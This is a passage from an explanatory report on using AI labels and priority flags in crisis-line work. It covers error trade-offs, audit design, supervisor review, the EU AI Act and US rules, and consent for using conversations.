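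The claim about mandatory reports is more plausible, because the duty to report abuse does not end with the conversation. In 1,000 conversations from the silent trial, counsellors recorded physical abuse in about nine. At a threshold of 0.25, FAIIR would suggest the label in about 26, including about 18 where the counsellor had not recorded it. A supervisor could read those 18 to find any disclosures the counsellor missed.

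This would be a good use of the model if even a few of the 18 contained a missed disclosure, but nobody has published a count. Some would involve abuse that the service has no duty to report, such as when an adult describes abuse from long ago. FAIIR would also miss one or two of the nine conversations that counsellors had labelled, so the supervisor's check could add to counsellors' own reports but could not replace them.

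### A missed emergency or an unwanted visit

The most detailed public figures on emergency interventions come from 988, the US national crisis line, which connects people to more than 200 local centres. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) analyses nearly two million calls that some of these centres answered between late 2019 and 2023. Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the line.

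Centres sent emergency services in 2.0% of the calls. About 0.85% of calls led to voluntary interventions and 0.83% to involuntary ones. In the other 0.28%, responders could not find the person. Among calls that counsellors rated as imminent risk, about a quarter led to voluntary interventions and another quarter to involuntary ones. The shares for imminent-risk calls are approximate because centres reported interventions and imminent-risk calls separately and may not have counted every intervention as an imminent-risk call.

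Even a small percentage of crisis contacts can involve many people. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, 988 has received more than 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month over the past year. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025) reports that in the median US state, 1% of crisis-centre contacts led to a police dispatch. If that share applied to 988, police would go out about 6,000 times a month. The true number could be quite different, because a median across states is not a national average. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* notes that Vibrant's data do not show how many involuntary interventions involved police and how many involved paramedics or others.

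Centres also differ in how readily they send help. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but a gap this wide suggests the centres also had different standards. A model trained on one centre's decisions would learn that centre's standard and could apply it at other centres.

Part of the difficulty is the idea of imminent risk. The 988 definition requires a desire and intent to die, the capability to act, and a need for urgent action. Drapeau accepts that two counsellors could apply this definition differently to the same call, and cites Simon's 2006 argument that the word "imminence" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists", since risk can change within minutes. A label with a precise-looking score could easily strengthen that impression of certainty.

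#### When nobody sends help

People miss emergencies even when no software is involved. Researchers who monitored calls to an earlier American network in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Centres sent emergency services in only six cases. In eight cases the caller changed their mind, but in ten the counsellor took no step to start an emergency intervention. This poor response led to the network's guidelines on imminent risk.

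In a 2012 study of eight centres, emergency services went to 77% of callers with an attempt in progress. The studies used different methods, so the guidelines may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the earlier calls are a reason not to rely on human judgement alone. A model that reminded counsellors to act could have helped in some of those ten cases.

#### When help arrives uninvited

An unwanted police visit can frighten or endanger the person and discourage others from asking for help. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of American adults worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, 40% that someone would force them to go to hospital, and 23% that they would end up in jail. CBS News, apparently citing the same poll, puts the first two worries at about one in five adults. The higher figures may apply to a narrower group of respondents, but by either count these worries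 are far more common than the outcomes people fear.

Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws on the experiences of people who have used crisis lines and calls for an end to all interventions without consent. People who have been harmed may be especially willing to contribute to such a report, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Drapeau told CBS News that he doubts services could abolish involuntary interventions completely, because someone may be injured in a suicide attempt during the call. That possibility strongly supports keeping them for attempts in progress, but gives much less reason to send police because of a prediction.

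The 988 policy requires counsellors to contact emergency services only as a last resort, when a suicide attempt is in progress or when someone at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to keep themselves safe after the counsellor has tried to find a less invasive solution. Counsellors cannot establish either condition from a label. They have to talk to the person to find out whether that person would accept another kind of help.

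### What happens in 10,000 contacts

An invented example shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Suppose 10,000 people contact a service and 1% of them are at imminent risk. The software has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 people at risk. Its specificity is 95%, so it leaves 95% of everyone else unflagged and wrongly flags 5%.

| | At imminent risk | Not at imminent risk | Total |
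|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flags are correct, even though both of the software's headline figures are at least 90%. If the service sent emergency help to all 585 flagged people, 495 of the visits would be mistakes, and the service would be sending help about three times as often as the 988 centres in Drapeau's data.

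Using the same flags to order a queue does much less harm. If each flagged person moves ahead of four others, the 9,415 unflagged people lose at most 2,340 places in total, or about a quarter of a place each on average. The delays would be unnoticeable on a quiet afternoon but could be long on a busy night, and some of the ten people the flags missed might be among those waiting.

These numbers depend on the share of people at risk. Centres in Drapeau's data rated 3.4% of calls as imminent risk. At a rate of 3%, the same software would produce 755 flags, 270 of them correct, and would miss 30 people instead of 10.

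#### Why a random audit finds so little

To look for missed people, a service might reread some of the unflagged conversations. In the example, a random sample of 500 would be expected to contain only about half a case:

500 × 10 ÷ 9,415 = 0.53

The sample would have a 58% chance of containing none of the ten. Finding none would provide little reassurance, because that result would still be plausible if the software had missed as many as 55 people, which would make its sensitivity only 62%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, staff would need to read about 2,400 conversations, a quarter of all those without a flag.

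Audits therefore need to concentrate on conversations where a miss is more likely, such as those where the counsellor recorded high risk, a supervisor joined, the service user suddenly stopped replying, or the score was just below the threshold. If 1,000 unflagged conversations met one of these conditions and contained eight of the ten missed people, reading half of them would find about four. Dividing four by one half, the share that staff read, gives an estimate of eight misses in this group.

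Auditing a small random sample is still worthwhile, because a targeted audit finds only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to look for. Neither kind of audit can find danger that the service user never mentioned.

### What each safeguard costs

The simplest way to protect counsellors from being swayed by a suggestion is to have them record their own judgement before seeing it. This takes a few seconds per conversation and causes some irritation when the model agrees. A warning of immediate danger is an exception, since counsellors shouldn't have to finish a form before seeing it. The software could save whatever the counsellor has already entered and then show the warning.

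Unflagged people need a guarantee that a human will answer them within a fixed time. According to a summary by Legis1, 988 sends calls to a national backup centre if a local centre has not answered within two minutes, and does the same for texts and chats after five minutes. This limits the wait without requiring anyone to predict risk, but staffing the backup centres is expensive. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports that call volume rose by about 87% between July 2022 and September 2025.

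#### A second person's approval

Supervisor confirmation prevents many unwanted interventions, but it can also stop necessary ones. Suppose supervisors review all 585 flags in the example, correctly confirm 90% of the real emergencies and wrongly confirm 10% of the false alarms. They would approve 81 necessary interventions and reduce the number of wrong ones from 495 to about 50, but the number of missed emergencies would rise from 10 to 19.

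Counsellors can recover some of those 19 if the supervisor's "no" means they should keep assessing the person. They also talk to the ten people the software never flagged. If they recognised the danger in eight of those ten conversations, the service would find 89 of the 100 people at risk. The estimate of eight assumes that counsellors ask about suicide as carefully as they would without software. It would be lower if the missing flag reassured them.

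#### A threshold that staff can keep up with

A service also has to decide how many flags its staff can read properly. The next table uses the same 10,000 people and assumes that each flag takes a supervisor five minutes to check:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | People missed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 1,283 | 5 | 107 |
| 90% | 95% | 585 | 10 | 49 |
| 75% | 98% | 273 | 25 | 23 |

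At Kids Help Phone's current volume, 10,000 text conversations would take about ten days. Using the threshold in the middle row would therefore take nearly five hours of supervisors' time a day. If only half of that time is available, the service can use the last row and miss 15 more people, or keep the middle row and let flags wait. It could also hire another supervisor, and managers should have to explain why if they reject that option, because setting a threshold to fit staffing is partly a decision about money.

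Ma and colleagues recommend estimating the weekly review workload and testing on consecutive live calls before use. Their own results leave performance on live calls uncertain. The best English-language model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set (89%), but with so few calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 97%. High-risk calls also made up 30% of the test set, so the model's precision would probably be much lower on a queue where such calls were rare.

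#### Checks on the system over time

Blind re-labelling gives the service reference labels that the suggestions have not influenced. If three experts each labelled the same 200 conversations, at five minutes per conversation, the work would take 50 hours in total. The service would need to repeat it after any major change to the model. Rare labels would need far more conversations. Most of this effort is best spent on labels that could affect someone's safety.

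An override log records what the model suggested, what the person chose, when, and why. It can show that staff accept every suggestion, or that they reject one label so often that it is no longer useful. Counsellors may reasonably worry that managers will use the log against them. Researchers from Washington University in St. Louis interviewed 28 crisis hotline workers in Missouri and found that counsellors sometimes exceeded recommended call lengths or adapted safety plans because the standard procedure did not suit the caller. Counting every override as an error would discourage this kind of judgement. A short list of reasons to choose from, with space for a comment, keeps the extra work manageable.

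Monitoring results by subgroup takes a long time when the subgroup is small. Suppose a community makes up 2% of contacts and 1% of its members are at imminent risk. There would be only two such people in 10,000 contacts, so collecting 50 cases would take 250,000 contacts. If only 17% of people shared their background, as at Kids Help Phone, it would take nearly 1.5 million. Asking everyone about their background would speed this up but would mean more questions for people in distress. For smaller communities, a service will learn more by reviewing every known missed case and unwanted intervention, and by asking community organisations what they have heard.

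Services should agree on a stopping rule before the model goes live, while nobody has a failing project to defend. A rule of stopping after one missed person would shut down the software in the example almost at once, since it misses 10 in 10,000 even when it works as expected. A service could instead look at each group of 20 people known to be at imminent risk and pause the software if it missed five or more. About 4% of groups would trigger a pause by chance if sensitivity were still 90%, compared with about 76% if sensitivity had fallen to 70%.

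Over 10,000 contacts, there would be five such groups and about a 20% chance of at least one unnecessary pause. That is tolerable if the service can easily return to its old procedure, which staff should practise. Some events should trigger an immediate review regardless of the statistics, such as a death after a missed flag, a police visit based on a label alone, or a software fault that displayed "low risk" for everyone.

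### When human review is only a signature

Requiring human approval can make an organisation look careful even when the software's output effectively determines the decisions. A supervisor who has 30 seconds per flag, sees a score but no transcript, and must justify every disagreement will approve most flags, whatever her training. If she approves a flag and the police then harm someone, the log will list her as the decision-maker and omit the managers who chose the threshold and the number of supervisors, even though they had more influence over the outcome.

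If a supervisor dismisses a flag for a real emergency after fifty false alarms that day, an inquiry could also easily call this human error and leave the system that produced the false alarms unchanged.

*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) examines AI support for counsellors at a text service in India. Counsellors valued the reduced stress and the help with noticing details they had missed. But the paper argues that counsellors' acceptance of the AI is not enough, because people who choose a human counsellor are owed someone "engaged, competent, and present". Its data come from one organisation at one time, so they cannot show whether counsellors become less engaged over the years.

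These are good arguments against weak review, but they do not show that a service would be safer with no review. Somebody still has to ask the service user what is happening, and the answer may contradict everything the model processed. Call workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County investigated many reports whose risk scores were wrongly low, which suggests people can add judgement when they have other information and the authority to use it.

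Services can also test whether supervisors exercise judgement when they review flags. Training sessions could include old cases with known answers, some of them wrongly flagged, and measure how many of the errors supervisors catch. If supervisors approve wrong flags almost as often as right ones, their approval adds little protection. Services can also set out in writing who is responsible for what. Managers would answer for the threshold and staffing, developers for faults they knew about, and supervisors for their decisions, given the time and information they had.

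### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk, including evaluating or classifying emergency calls and setting priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical help. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples close to crisis work. Software that identifies life-threatening calls in a queue and alerts a human call-taker counts as high-risk, even though the call-taker makes the decision. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk under this heading.

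It is less clear whether a crisis line's conversations are emergency calls. The Act does not define the term, and the Commission suggests drawing on EU telecommunications law. That law describes an emergency communication as a request for help from emergency services, made to a public authority or to a private organisation that the state recognises for this purpose. Someone who texts a charity because they feel alone does not easily fit that description.

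In another example, however, the Commission classifies as high-risk a chatbot that assesses the urgency of chats with "emergency mental health services". A priority flag at a crisis service does a similar job, although it does not talk to anyone. A tool meant to decide when the service sends an ambulance would probably count as high-risk whatever the conversation is called, because setting priorities for emergency dispatch is covered separately. Labels that a counsellor adds to finished conversations for statistics probably fall outside the high-risk category.

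The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life or character. Scoring a person's suicide risk could well meet that definition, so a crisis service should be cautious about relying on the exemption.

For high-risk uses, Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Giving a supervisor 30 seconds and no transcript would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The Act does not require a second person to confirm each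 decision in this setting, so the scale above is stricter than the Act for emergency interventions.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A notice from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by separate EU safety laws. That later date could apply to a crisis service's software if it qualified as a medical device. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, and that version may give services a clear answer about crisis lines.

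### Rules in the United States

No US federal law appears to specifically cover AI that labels crisis conversations. For 988 centres, the most directly relevant rule is the network's safety policy, which makes emergency services a last resort however the counsellor learned of the danger. According to CBS News, a 2024 federal plan also calls for states to report how many contacts lead to a police dispatch. If centres recorded whether an AI flag contributed to each dispatch, the same reports could show whether the software was increasing police dispatches.

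State laws vary, so a service should get legal advice for each state where it works, especially before a label affects who receives an intervention. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently or detect clients' emotions or mental states. The law exempts peer support, so its effect on a crisis line staffed by volunteers is uncertain. Many counsellors also have a duty under state law to report child abuse, whether or not AI suggests a label.

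### Consent and the use of conversations

People may agree to a counsellor reading their messages without expecting software to analyse them or a company to learn from them. In 2022, reporters revealed that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had created. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, explains that Loris was to build customer-service software and share its profits with the charity. Crisis Text Line did not sell the data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, condemned the arrangement as a violation of public trust, and the charity soon ended it.

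The plan was meant to fund free crisis support, which is a defensible purpose. But the people who wrote those messages were looking for help, and few would have guessed that their words might be used to improve a customer-service product. Removing names did not resolve that objection. Neville also points out that people in crisis may be unable to read or fully understand a privacy policy, so a link to one is weak evidence of consent.

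Before the conversation, a service can explain in one plain sentence that software helps to order the queue and that a person will answer. It can wait until afterwards, when the service user is calmer, to ask permission to use the conversation for training or research. Refusing should have no effect on the help they get. Allowing people to opt out of the priority flag is harder, because someone who did so could wait longer than flagged people even if they were in danger. This risk is another reason for a maximum wait.

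Telling people that a crisis service uses software may deter some from contacting it. In an Australian survey that Neville cites, about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. The question was about automation in general, so a label that only a counsellor sees might worry fewer people. Concealing the software would still be risky, as the reaction to the Loris arrangement showed.

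Local processing can reduce the privacy risk. In the Lebanese study, the helpline transcribed its calls and removed names on its own premises, so Ma and colleagues never received the recordings. That protection fails if counsellors use other tools informally. One Crisis Text Line volunteer told Neville about pasting parts of real conversations into ChatGPT to get ideas for replies. A ban on this will probably work better if the service also gives counsellors an approved tool for the same purpose.

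### Guidance from professional bodies

The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) has a taskforce on AI that plans to publish policy briefs, position statements and guidance. The interests listed in IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* are chatbot safety, fair access in poorer countries, the involvement of people with lived experience, and research quality. The document does not set rules for suggested labels or priority flags, so for now services have to write their own.

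Trans Lifeline states that its support is always led by humans and not shaped by machine learning, while Crisis Text Line uses AI for triage and training but has human counsellors handle every conversation. Neville argues that clear public policies like these let people choose a service they trust. Such policies are most useful when they specify what the software can affect, because "a human is always involved" could mean anything from a careful review to a quick click.

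The review by Crawford and colleagues should show how other crisis lines handle safety, privacy and fairness in practice. It will leave out policy and ethics papers that contain no original research, so it is unlikely to produce a ready-made set of rules. It also excludes systems based only on fixed rules, such as a word list used to decide who waits longest, even though such a list can affect an urgent decision as much as a language model can.
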